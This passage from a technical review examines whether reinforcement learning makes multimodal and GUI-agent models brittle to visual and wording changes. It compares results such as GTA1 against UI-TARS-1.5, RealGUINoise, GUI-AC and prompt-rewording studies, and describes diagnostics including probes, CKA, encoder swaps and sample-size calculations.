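GTA1 lost 2.6 points less to the zoom than UI-TARS-1.5, its starting point, on direct instructions and 2.5 points more on relational ones. It lost more than the base model on both, by 0.3 points on direct instructions and 3.0 points on relational ones. Based on the flip rates, the 3.0-point difference has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, so chance could easily produce it.

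GTA1 also had more correct relational answers to lose. With the zoom, its accuracy fell by 12 per cent relative to unchanged pages, compared with 11 per cent for the base model and 15 per cent for UI-TARS-1.5. Restyling and smaller text show no consistent extra loss either. GRPO may have added a little brittleness to the zoom, but these figures don't suggest that it caused most of that brittleness.

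These results also don't isolate the effect of GRPO. GTA1 was trained on additional interface data as well as with a different objective, and each model was tested with its own prompt and output format. ByteDance has not published the full recipe for UI-TARS-1.5, so Wang and colleagues list the training stages of the original UI-TARS. In its announcement of version 1.5, ByteDance credits reinforcement learning with improving the model's reasoning, so the model labelled "SFT, DPO" may also have been trained with RL.

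The same uncertainty affects the most favourable result for RL, the rise in relational accuracy from 35.0 to 65.8 per cent. The group suggests that rewarding clicks in the right place teaches spatial relations better than SFT does. GTA1's behaviour did become narrower in one respect, since written reasoning lowered its accuracy under every condition but helped the other two models with relational instructions. The cause may be the unfamiliar format rather than RL itself, because GTA1 had learned to output bare coordinates and the group had to adapt a reasoning prompt from UI-TARS-1.5 for it.

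### Training on perturbed screens

If models are brittle because their training screens all look alike, training on more varied screens should help. Roboticists call this domain randomization. They vary textures and lighting in a simulator so that a policy cannot depend on any one appearance. Wang and colleagues tried it with supervised fine-tuning. They generated restyled, zoomed and small-text pages, kept those that passed a filter based on a 30-billion-parameter teacher model, and trained UI-TARS-1.5 on them with rank-8 LoRA.

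| Training data | Accuracy, unchanged pages | Zoom drop, direct | Zoom drop, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500 altered pages, all kinds | 63.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 25,000 pages, mostly altered, one pass | 62.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 25,000 pages, mostly altered, three passes | 61.4 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 25,000 ordinary examples, one pass | 62.9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Training on altered pages did not reduce the drop in accuracy from zooming, and the longest training run also lowered accuracy on desktop screens in another benchmark, ScreenSpot-v2, by about 6 points. The group attributes this to the adapters memorising artefacts of the alterations instead of learning to ignore them.

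For most of these runs, a simpler explanation is that the training hardly changed the model. The adapters had only 0.042 per cent as many trainable parameters as the model has parameters, and every run but the longest stayed within half a point of the starting accuracy. The filter may also have removed the hardest screens, which would have been the most useful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one conservative recipe, so the result gives little evidence about whether larger updates, or RL on the same pages, would work.

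The last row of the table is also the closest the study comes to comparing SFT with GRPO. The SFT examples come from the same five public collections as GTA1's training data, and both runs started from UI-TARS-1.5. GTA1 averaged 79.3 on unchanged pages, while the SFT model stayed at 62.9. However, the SFT run trained fewer weights on fewer examples, which makes the comparison much weaker.

### Fonts, colours and the software around the model

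A design theme changes the typeface and colour of the text along with much else, so none of these pages isolates either one. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven agent programs on 207 web and mobile tasks on live pages, using 42 kinds of disturbance. Separate disturbances change a web page's typeface, shrink its text or give the text a low-contrast colour. Others squeeze lines or letters together or add a heavy shadow. A task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

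Visual disturbances lowered the completion rate by 16.0 per cent relative to clean pages, less than disturbances to timing (35.3 per cent), to the meaning of the content (26.7) or to how controls behave (23.1). The visual category also includes cookie banners, videos that cover the page and rotated phone screens, so the 16.0 per cent figure does not isolate the effect of changing a font.

Wu and colleagues do not compare any model before and after RL, but the differences among programs running on the same model still bear on the question of cause. Six of the programs ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. Among the six, Self-Operating Computer, which chooses screen coordinates from a screenshot, lost 10.1 per cent under visual disturbances. Browser-Use, which selects numbered page elements and also receives the page's structure, lost 41.4 per cent. Both operate web pages and used the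 same model, so RL cannot account for the gap between them.

OpenManus shows even more clearly that failure on a visually changed page need not be a failure of vision. In this set-up it received only messages and text from its tools, with no screenshots, and it still lost 6.2 per cent. Some visual disturbances evidently change the page's code or block its controls, so even an agent that receives no images can fail on them.

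Besides the high flip rate under restyling, the benchmark showed changes in behavior that completion rates don't capture. When an agent completed a task on both the clean and the disturbed page, its actions in the two runs still differed by an average of 0.81 insertions, deletions or substitutions per step of the clean run.

### New interfaces instead of altered ones

In *GUI-AC*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) include scores from before RL, but they test different interfaces, not altered copies of one screen. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with RL on mobile apps, then desktop programs, then web pages, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a KL coefficient of 0.04. After each stage, they tested the model on all three.

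They compared four training schemes, three of which differ in how they score a predicted box. The SE-GUI variant rewards overlap with the target and closeness to its centre, GUI-G² uses a reward that falls off smoothly around the target, and GUI-AiF rewards varied points and regions. GUI-AC, the group's own method, also adjusts the GRPO update. The table shows percentage accuracy on web pages after training only on mobile apps.

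| Test | Before RL | SE-GUI variant | GUI-G² | GUI-AiF | GUI-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V1, web text | 80.9 | 73.9 | 72.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| ScreenSpot-V1, web icons | 64.1 | 55.1 | 51.2 | 65.1 | 70.0 |
| ScreenSpot-V2, web text | 76.9 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| ScreenSpot-V2, web icons | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 68.5 |

Training on mobile apps with GUI-G² lowered the score on web icons by 12.9 points on the first version of the test but raised it by 0.3 points on the second, a corrected version. The large loss may therefore be due more to flaws in the first test than to the model. The losses on web text are more credible because they appear in both versions.

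All four runs started from the same model, and whether web accuracy rose or fell depended on the scheme. A narrow run of RL can harm performance on unfamiliar interfaces, but RL does not always do so. Results were also mixed in a similar test with screen resolution. After training on web pages of normal resolution, average accuracy on high-resolution professional software fell from 16.1 per cent to 14.7 with GUI-G² but rose to 19.4 with GUI-AC.

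Lin and colleagues trace the harm to what happens when the interface changes during training. The policy assigns high probability to clicks that suited the old layout, while the few clicks that happen to hit the new target have low probability. Ordinary clipping then limits how fast those rare successes can become more likely. GUI-AC loosens the upper limit for correct answers whose probability is below the group's average:

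$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon_0\,\big(1+k(1-\hat p_i)\big)$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the share of sampled answers that score above a threshold, $\epsilon_0 = 0.2$ is the usual limit and $k = 3$. If one click in four succeeds, then $\epsilon_i$ = 0.2 × (1 + 3 × 0.75) = 0.65. The probability of a rare success can then grow by 65 per cent before the clip applies, instead of the usual 20 per cent. The method also increases the penalty for confident mistakes, in this case by 15 per cent.

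After all three stages, GUI-AC averaged 84.0 per cent on ScreenSpot-V1, compared with 81.7 for GUI-AiF and 77.1 for GUI-G². Loosening the clip alone gave 82.3, and strengthening the penalty alone gave 82.1. Both adjustments act on click probabilities and add no reward for better visual features, so the gains are consistent with old clicking habits causing a good part of the problem, but they don't rule out changes in the features.

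### RL and supervised training on changed images

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it on images that looked different from the training images. In the first task, the model sees four playing cards and has to combine their numbers to make 24. They trained it on black suits and tested it on red ones, which should not matter because a card's suit does not affect its value. In the second task, the model follows directions through street-level photographs. They trained it on New York and tested it on other cities.

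RL and further SFT both started from a model that had already gone through some SFT. On red cards, RL with PPO raised accuracy from 23.6 to 41.2 per cent, while further SFT lowered it to 13.7. On navigation in the other cities, RL raised success from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent, while further SFT lowered it to 11.1. The navigation test had only 18 routes, so these rates equal 3, 14 and 2 successes, but the improvement under RL is still too large to dismiss as noise.

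A policy that gets better at red cards after practising only on black ones has not lost the ability to read them. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from RL, because the methods also differed in what the model practised. The RL model sampled its own attempts and could revise them after feedback from a verifier, whereas the SFT model imitated given answers. The gap between scores on familiar and changed images could also widen while the score on changed images rises, if the score on familiar images rises faster.

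Reinforcement learning shows a smaller advantage over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in robotics. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), Liu, Gao and colleagues trained OpenVLA to pick up objects in simulation and tested it with unfamiliar tables, textures laid over the scene and visual noise. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, generalised clearly better than SFT to new objects, new instructions and disturbances during the movement, but the two were about equally robust to visual changes. The training scenes already varied in appearance, which may have helped both methods.

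That is evidence against RL being a special cause of visual brittleness in robots, but it isn't evidence that RL removes it. Imitation learning alone can make policies severely brittle, as it did with the π0 policies of Ruiz and colleagues.

### Brittleness to rewording

RL clearly added brittleness in a study that varied the wording of the prompts but not the images. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train separate Qwen2.5-VL-7B models on exam, medical and document questions. They froze the vision encoder and trained the projector and the language model. Then they tested each model with the prompt wording used in training and with up to 15 other templates that had the same meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, and the last column applies the formula for added brittleness.

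| Benchmark | Before RL, usual wording | Before RL, reworded | After GRPO, usual wording | After GRPO, reworded | Added brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA (pathology) | 43.0 | 42.4 | 48.1 | 41.4 | 6.1 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 68.4 | 69.6 | 70.1 | 65.7 | 5.6 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 64.7 | 66.3 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 3.9 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 66.8 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 66.7 | 2.8 |
| MMK12 (school exams) | 53.1 | 54.1 | 54.9 | 54.1 | 1.8 |
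| OlympiadBench (physics) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| GMAI-MMBench (medicine) | 44.8 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 39.7 | 0.0 |

With the usual wording, GRPO improved five of the seven scores. With other wordings, the trained models beat the original only on VQA-RAD and did worse on five benchmarks. Rewording left the original model's average unchanged but lowered the GRPO models' average by 2.9 points. In the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the added brittleness was smaller, about 1.6 points on average. Tang and colleagues treat differences below about 1.5 points as inconclusive.

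These losses came from how the language model responded to the words, not from vision, because rewording a question does not change a trained model's visual tokens for the picture.

The group blames both the reward and the narrow range of prompts. The usual reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1, for the right format and the right answer. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore earns as little as a wrong one. If a share $p_f$ of answers has the right format and a share $p_c$ is correct, and the two are independent, then the part of the variance in reward that reflects correctness among well-formatted answers is

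$$\Phi=\frac{1-p_c}{1-p_f\,p_c}$$

For $p_c = 0.5$ and $p_f = 0.6$, this is 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71. The other 29 per cent only separates good formatting from bad, so early training strongly rewards the model for learning one particular format.

The narrow range of prompts matters because policies that behave identically on every training prompt earn the same reward. If every training prompt requests the same format, a policy that follows the requested format and one that always uses that format both earn full reward. If a tenth of the prompts in real use request a different format, the second policy fails on those. The accounting policy's habit of clicking a fixed position is the same kind of shortcut.

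On this account, more varied prompts should help. Using five templates instead of one in GRPO did reduce the average loss, from 2.9 points to 1.1, and the group's full method reduced it to 0.1. The full method also scores format separately from correctness, and it trains the model to answer consistently under small, deliberately harmful changes to the instruction's numerical representation. This consistency training may not matter much, because varied templates with separate scoring did about as well without it on the exam questions.

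Tang and colleagues also ran a broader test that combines rewording with image changes such as cropping, rotation, noise and inverted colours. A drop in this test can be misleading without the original model for comparison. On DocVQA, GRPO's score fell by 22.8 points, but the original model's fell by 20.7. This 2.1-point difference is smaller than the 2.8-point difference from rewording alone. On VQA-RAD, GRPO lost 12.1 points while the original model gained 1.4, a much larger difference than rewording alone produced. Image changes may partly explain this, but the test also inserts distracting sentences and changes the form of the questions, and the published scores combine the effects of all these changes.

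In a separate experiment, the group applied the harmful changes to the representation of the image, the text or both during training. Training against text changes protected the model from rewording but not from altered images. Protecting it from altered images required training against image changes. This is more encouraging than the LoRA result on altered web pages, but the two experiments differ in many ways that could matter. Tang's group used RL, updated the whole language model and searched for the changes that hurt it most, while Wang's group trained a very small adapter to imitate correct clicks on preset designs.

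## Tests that separate encoder damage from other causes

Anyone with checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights) from before and after RL can test these explanations directly. Most tests come from work on image classifiers or on robots trained by imitation. Several are proposals that nobody seems to have tried on a multimodal model trained by RL.

### The same changed images for both checkpoints

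If the RL-trained accounting policy fails on a new layout, the earlier checkpoint must be tested on the same screens before the failure can be attributed to RL. Both checkpoints should receive identical image files, prompts and resolution settings, and both should give their most probable answer so that random sampling doesn't add differences. Each test screen should change one thing, such as the button's position, the typeface or the zoom. The difference between the two checkpoints' drops in accuracy then measures the added brittleness, and the flip rate measures how many individual answers changed, including changes that cancel out in the average.

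The questions also have to depend on the image. Without the images, the untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, Ye and colleagues found that it kept only 27 per cent. This difference nearly disappears in raw accuracy, which includes correct guesses: the model kept 85 per cent on MathVerse and 83 per cent on BLINK. A model could therefore lose much of its visual ability with little effect on its MathVerse score.

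Some apparent losses are due to answer format, which probably explains a robot model's near-zero POPE score. Testers should count the answers the scoring program can't read, separately for each checkpoint. They can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of answers. If a policy has learned to output only clicks, they can test its reading by showing "Save" and "Send" in a serif font at unfamiliar positions and telling it to click one of them. Ye's group separated the questions on which the untrained model already gave a readable answer from the rest, but they caution that this split does not measure how much of a gain is due to format.

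Comparing the encoder and projector weights saved before and after RL, including any LoRA adapters, is also useful. If they are identical, RL cannot have damaged the encoder.

### Probing the encoder

If the weights differ, a probe can show whether the features still hold the information that the policy needs. Let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy of a probe trained on features from checkpoint $i$ and tested on features from checkpoint $j$, where 0 means before RL and 1 means after it. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines representation forgetting as the drop in accuracy when each checkpoint gets its own probe:

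$$\text{representation forgetting}=a_{00}-a_{11}$$

For the accounting policy, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Collect screenshots that the RL run did not use, and label the properties to test, such as whether a button reads "Save" or "Send". Include equal numbers of each, so that guessing scores 50 per cent.
2. Split the screenshots into training and test sets by page design. A random split would put nearly identical screens in both sets, and the probe could succeed by recognising the page. Ruiz and colleagues took the same precaution with robot footage by keeping all the frames of an episode together.
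3. Run both encoders on the same images and save the features before and after each projector. In Qwen3-VL, this includes the DeepStack features.
4. For small details, keep the vectors of the patches that cover the label. The old Save button filled four of a thousand visual tokens, so an average over the whole screen would hardly reflect it.
5. Train a separate probe for each checkpoint with the same settings and several random starts, and compare them on the test screens.

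The images need to be fixed in advance because a policy's actions determine its next input. Two checkpoints operating the program would soon receive different screens. Ruiz's group avoided this by recording robot trajectories once and giving each checkpoint the same frames.

The labels should include properties that the RL task never rewarded, such as whether letters have serifs, the colour of text, the number of icons or the orientation of an object in a photograph. According to the erosion argument, the ability to recognise these properties is most at risk. A study of a text model gives another reason to test beyond the training task. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's internal features before and after RL on reasoning. The features stayed stable on inputs like those in training, but drifted substantially in the early and middle layers on inputs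 that involved software tools.

No published GRPO experiment seems to meet all of this test's requirements. Zhang and colleagues probed the encoder before and during RL, but only for properties that mattered in their games, such as the number of holes in a map. Song and colleagues used general photographs, but did not report how the encoder scored before the training they compared.

A successful probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) gives an example from machine unlearning, which tries to make a network forget chosen data. Several methods reduced an image classifier's accuracy on one class to zero, yet a linear probe could still recover that class from the features. The paper treats probing as a useful but incomplete check.

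A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the probe may be too weak, as the encoder probe in FrozenLake apparently was. Running both a linear probe and a small neural network reduces this risk. But a powerful probe could learn to recognise letters from barely processed features, so the tester should also run the same probe on an encoder with random weights.

### What CKA can miss

CKA needs no labels, which makes it a tempting substitute for probes. Let $X$ contain the old features, with one row per image and one column per feature, and let $Y$ contain the new features for the same images. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

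$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced this use of CKA. Rotating all the features together, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves the score unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does not.

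Kornblith's group chose these properties deliberately. They proved that a measure unaffected by all invertible linear changes is useless when there are fewer images than features, because it gives all full-rank sets of features the same score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common network component, makes invertible linear changes that affect behaviour.

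A small example shows what the score can hide. Suppose an encoder gives each label two features. The first is 2 for "Save" and −2 for "Send", and the second is 1 for a serif font and −1 for sans-serif. The four possible labels are then

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\\-2&1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

A reader fitted to these features answers "Save" whenever the first number is positive, and is always right.

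Suppose training rotates the features by 90 degrees, so that $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes $(-x_2,x_1)$. Serif "Save" moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), and sans-serif "Save" from (2, −1) to (1, 2). The matrix $Y^\top X$ has entries 0, −4, 16 and 0, whose squares sum to 272. Both factors in the denominator are √272, so CKA is exactly 1. A retrained probe can recover the word perfectly from the second number. But the old reader still uses the first number, which now depends on the font, so it classifies every sans-serif label as "Save" and every serif label as "Send", and gets half of them right.

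The table compares the rotation with two other changes to the same features.

| Change to the features | CKA | Old reader, word | Retrained probe, word | Retrained probe, font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 1.00 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Font feature multiplied by 4 | 0.47 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Font feature set to zero | 0.97 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The harmless change has the lowest CKA score. Erasing the font completely lowers the score by only 0.03, because CKA gives most weight to the directions where the features vary most. An unrewarded visual detail might well lie in a direction with little variation.

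Real networks show similar discrepancies. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that arbitrary rotations of a trained network's features disrupt the network but leave CKA unchanged. It also found that two networks' features could work well together after a suitable transformation and still have a much lower CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes experiments that altered features to reach a chosen CKA score with little effect on the networks' behaviour. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), CKA poorly predicted how networks trained from different random seeds would behave on corrupted images, with rank correlations from about −0.15 to 0.16 across 16 kinds of corruption.

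CKA can also be too high when it is computed on few images. For two unrelated sets of random features, with $p$ features and $n$ images, the ordinary formula gives roughly $p/(p+n)$. With 2,048 features, that is about 0.80 for 500 images and 0.09 for 20,000. Real features are correlated, which makes the inflation smaller, but a CKA of 0.8 on a few hundred images is still weak evidence that an encoder was preserved.

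Behaviour can also change when CKA stays near 1. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports CKA above 0.998 between the versions of three text models before and after RL. In the same study, RL enabled Granite-3.3 models to solve problems they had previously failed. CKA is therefore most useful for choosing which layers to probe.

### The old probe on the new features

The rotation example suggests also testing the old probe on the new features without retraining it. Its accuracy, $a_{01}$, is 50 per cent in the example, while $a_{00}$ and $a_{11}$ are both 100 per cent. The gap $a_{11}-a_{01}$ measures how much of the information is still in the features but in a form the old probe can no longer read. If the retrained probe does badly too, the encoder has probably lost information, or at least made it much harder to extract.

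An intermediate version fits a linear map from the new features to the old ones and then applies the old probe. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) did this with image classifiers that learned one task after another. The map restored most of the lost probe accuracy, but some of the loss remained with all but one of the training methods. Most of the detailed information was therefore still present but encoded differently, and some had apparently degraded.

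Ruiz's group ran a test similar to the old-probe test when they applied probes trained on ordinary scenes to altered ones. The transferred probe did worst of the three they compared in 92.9 per cent of cases when predicting the handled object's position, and in 96.6 per cent when predicting the gripper's. However, they compared scenes within one checkpoint, not checkpoints before and after training, and their model was trained by imitation. Nobody seems to have applied an old probe to the encoder of a multimodal model after RL.

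Their version would also help in studying brittleness. A tester could train a probe on sans-serif labels and test it on serif ones, separately for each checkpoint. If the drop in accuracy from sans-serif to serif grew after RL, the encoder would have become less consistent across fonts, even if a probe trained on both fonts still succeeded.

A failing old probe does not mean that the policy is failing, since the language model may have adapted to the new features.

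### Swapping the encoders

A more direct test pairs each encoder, old and new, with each language model, old and new, and runs the same changed images through all four combinations. The projector has to go with either the encoder or the language model, most naturally the encoder. This test would be new for RL-trained multimodal models, so the accuracies in the table are invented.

| Invented case | Old encoder, old language model | New encoder, old language model | Old encoder, new language model | New encoder, new language model |
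|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse with the new encoder | 90 | 70 | 88 | 69 |
| Worse with the new language model | 90 | 89 | 71 | 70 |
| Worse only when mixed | 90 | 60 | 62 | 89 |
| Both effects at once | 90 | 60 | 75 | 70 |

In the top row, the new encoder lowers the score by about 20 points with either language model, which suggests that the encoder is the cause. In the next row, the new language model lowers the score by about 19 points with either encoder.

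The third case looks like severe damage if one tests only the new encoder with the old language model, since accuracy falls from 90 to 60. But the complete new model scores 89. Its two parts changed together, and each now works badly with the other's old partner. This is the rotation example in a full model. The size of the mismatch is

$$I = A_{\text{new,new}}-A_{\text{new,old}}-A_{\text{old,new}}+A_{\text{old,old}}$$

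where each $A$ is an accuracy and the encoder comes first in the subscript. In the mixed-only case, $I$ = 89 − 60 − 62 + 90 = 57, compared with 1 in the top row and 0 in the next.

The last row is harder to interpret because the drops in the mixed pairs combine loss and mismatch. The complete model has lost 20 points, and $I$ = 70 − 60 − 75 + 90 = 25. Even the top row doesn't prove that the encoder lost information. The encoder might represent the same information differently, and the language model might have changed too little to use it.

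Retraining the language model can show whether the encoder lost information during reinforcement learning. The tester freezes the encoders from before and after reinforcement learning, connects each to an identical copy of the old language model, and trains only the projector and language model on the same varied images for the same number of steps. If the model with the new encoder catches up with the one using the old encoder, the new encoder's features still held the information. If it stays behind, they probably lost some. The model with the old encoder needs the same training because extra practice may raise its score too. Both encoders have to stay frozen because they could otherwise relearn what they had lost. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* reports the closest published test, which isolated and retrained encoders after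 SFT and GRPO.

Model stitching, a version that needs less compute, trains only a small layer connecting the front of one network to the back of another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that stitching and CKA can lead to quite different conclusions, and that CKA's values are harder to interpret.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) used a similar swap earlier, on image classifiers trained on five classes of small photographs and then on five others. Resetting the layers nearest the output to their weights from before the second round of training restored much of the accuracy on the original classes, while resetting those nearest the image helped far less. The layers nearest the output had also changed most, as measured by CKA. But the paper also reports a training method that avoided forgetting despite arbitrarily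 large changes in those layers, so a large change doesn't have to cause a loss.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* reports the closest experiment on RL-trained multimodal models, which swapped thirds of the network between checkpoints from before and after RL. The resulting hybrids could be unpredictable, scoring below or above both original checkpoints. In the MMR1 family, RL raised the vision score from 44 to 50, but a hybrid with only the middle and late thirds from the RL model scored 37. In the Revisual family, RL lowered the score from 40 to 35, but a hybrid with the early and late thirds from the RL model scored 46. The swapped layers included any encoder and projector built into them, so these experiments did not isolate the encoder.

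### Whether the language model uses the features

If the encoder passes these tests, the cause probably lies in the language model. Researchers can examine this by blocking attention from the answer to the image, layer by layer, and comparing the effects before and after RL. If the policy has come to rely on a memorised position, the blocking should reduce its performance less after RL than before.

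Blocking attention itself disturbs a network, so the test needs a control. As controls in their robot experiments, Shi and colleagues blocked the instruction in π0.5 during action generation, which lowered performance by only 1.3 points, and a newline token in OpenVLA, which lowered it by 0.4. The collapses they saw after blocking the image or the prompt therefore came from losing those specific routes, not from blocking attention in general. After one route is blocked, others can still carry visual information, as OpenVLA's prompt tokens did.

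Another test replaces the real image with a black one and gives the model a written description. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* counts a mathematics question as a success for "vision-to-reasoning alignment" only if the model answers correctly both from the real image and from the description. Failures are more useful for diagnosis. If the accounting policy clicks correctly when the description puts the centre of the Save button at (120, 90), but not when the real image shows it there, the model can still follow the instruction and produce a valid click, so the problem lies in extracting the position from the image, either in the encoder or in the layers that read it. If it clicks the old spot despite the description, the habit lies in the language model.

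### Repeating the run with one thing changed

Tests on two checkpoints can locate a loss but can't show which part of the training caused it. Finding the cause requires repeating the RL run with one setting changed and the same starting model, prompts, data order, reward and number of samples.

Freezing the encoder is the most informative change. If only the model with a trainable encoder loses its grounding, the encoder's updates contribute to the loss. Ye's 400-step runs lacked this control, so adding it is perhaps the most useful next experiment.

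Freezing part of the network can make the overall result worse, though, because the rest has to do all the adapting. When *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* froze the middle third of the language model during RL, the vision score fell to 25, compared with 33 after ordinary RL and 34 before RL. A frozen-encoder run should therefore go through the same probes and changed-image tests as the others.

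Repeating the run with a lower learning rate tests whether update size matters. Under the random-walk model of erosion, a third of the learning rate would do a ninth of the damage over the same number of steps, or a third of the damage if the run needed three times as many steps to reach the same task accuracy. Comparing the runs at equal task accuracy is fairer, since at equal steps a slower run might look safe only because it had learned less. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* varied the learning rate and length of GRPO runs on image classification, but it does not report how encoder features compare at equal task accuracy.

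Training on gray images shows how much of a change can occur without visual evidence. The effect of real images is the gain from training on them minus the gain from training on gray ones, with both models tested on real images at the same training step. Ye's group ran this control on multimodal models trained using GRPO with a frozen encoder. If a loss also appears after training on gray images, as some of the grounding losses did, it does not come from the content of the training images.

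The two runs may differ in more than their images. On Ye's constructed scenes, the models trained on real images earned more than 97 per cent of the available reward for correct answers at step 30, while the three gray-trained models whose rewards the group lists earned 2 to 5 per cent. A gray-trained model might keep an old ability only because training barely changed it, so the tester should report how far the weights moved in each run. If the encoder is trainable, it is also worth running the gray control with a frozen encoder, because gradients from blank canvases could alter the encoder's features.

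Runs being compared also need to restart at the same steps. Ye's constructed-scene runs restarted three times before step 100, and each restart replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the current one, so the penalty no longer kept the model near its original behaviour. The comparisons at step 30 avoid this problem because they end before any restart. The 400-step runs were also trained in segments, and a frozen-encoder repeat would have to follow the same schedule.

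### How many images and runs

Suppose a share $f$ of the paired outcomes flips between the two conditions, and the net change is $d$. With $n$ independent pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the net change is approximately

$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{f-d^2}{n}}$$

For small changes, the $d^2$ term has little effect on the interval. If 15 per cent of the outcomes flip, 390 pairs give an interval of ±1.96 × √(0.15/390) ≈ ±3.8 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes 0.15 × (1.96/0.01)² ≈ 5,800 pairs.

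These numbers are minimums. With 390 pairs, a real drop of 3.8 points would reach significance only about half the time, and a drop would have to be about 5.5 points to be detected four times out of five. Added brittleness is harder to measure because it is the difference between two drops. If the flips in the two checkpoints were unrelated, the interval would widen to ±5.4 points with 390 pages, and narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 11,500 pages. Related checkpoints tend to fail on the same pages, which should narrow the interval somewhat. Using several pages from one website widens it, because those pages aren't fully independent.

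The same formula gives a rough check on Ye's results. At step 400 of the first long run, the interval for the change in pair accuracy was −8.2 to −1.7 points on 600 pairs, a width which implies that about 17 per cent of the pairs had changed outcome.

Testing on more images does not measure how much the result would vary between training runs. In four repeats of the 30-step comparison, real images improved performance on the older grounding test by an average of 14.1 points more than gray ones, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points between repeats. With that much variation, the 95 per cent interval for an average of four repeats is about ±4.6 points. The two long runs scored 4.8 and 4.2 points below the base model on grounding, so a study of losses that small would need more than four repeats, or less variation between them.

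Because a small test can easily miss a loss, failing to detect one does not show that RL caused none. The tester should decide in advance what size of change would be negligible and check that the whole interval for the measured change lies within that limit. Ye's group set the limit at 5 points for grounding after 100 training steps on geometry problems. The 90 per cent interval for the average change was −0.3 to 4.0 points, so the change counted as equivalent to zero under that limit, but it would not have under a limit of 3 points.

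### From results to causes

The table shows the pattern each cause would produce on its own when the RL-trained model fails a task on changed images. "Worse" and "unchanged" are relative to the pre-RL checkpoint. A real model may combine several patterns, and no study of an RL-trained multimodal model has yet run the full set of tests.

| Likely cause | Model before RL on the same images | Probes on the new encoder | Swaps and retraining | Further evidence |
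|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information lost from the encoder | Succeeds | Old and retrained probes both worse | New encoder worse with either language model, and still behind after the reader is retrained | A matched run with a frozen encoder keeps the ability |
| Features moved but recoverable | Succeeds | Old probe worse, retrained probe unchanged | New encoder worse with the old language model, but catches up after the reader is retrained | CKA may be high or low |
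| Altered use by the language model | Succeeds | Both unchanged | New language model worse with either encoder | The loss also appears with a frozen encoder; clicks may land on the old position |
| Brittleness from before RL | Already fails | Both unchanged, whether good or poor | All four combinations fail | Added brittleness is near zero |
| Output-format failure | Succeeds | Both unchanged | New language model worse with either encoder | Many unreadable answers; accuracy recovers when the model chooses among fixed options |
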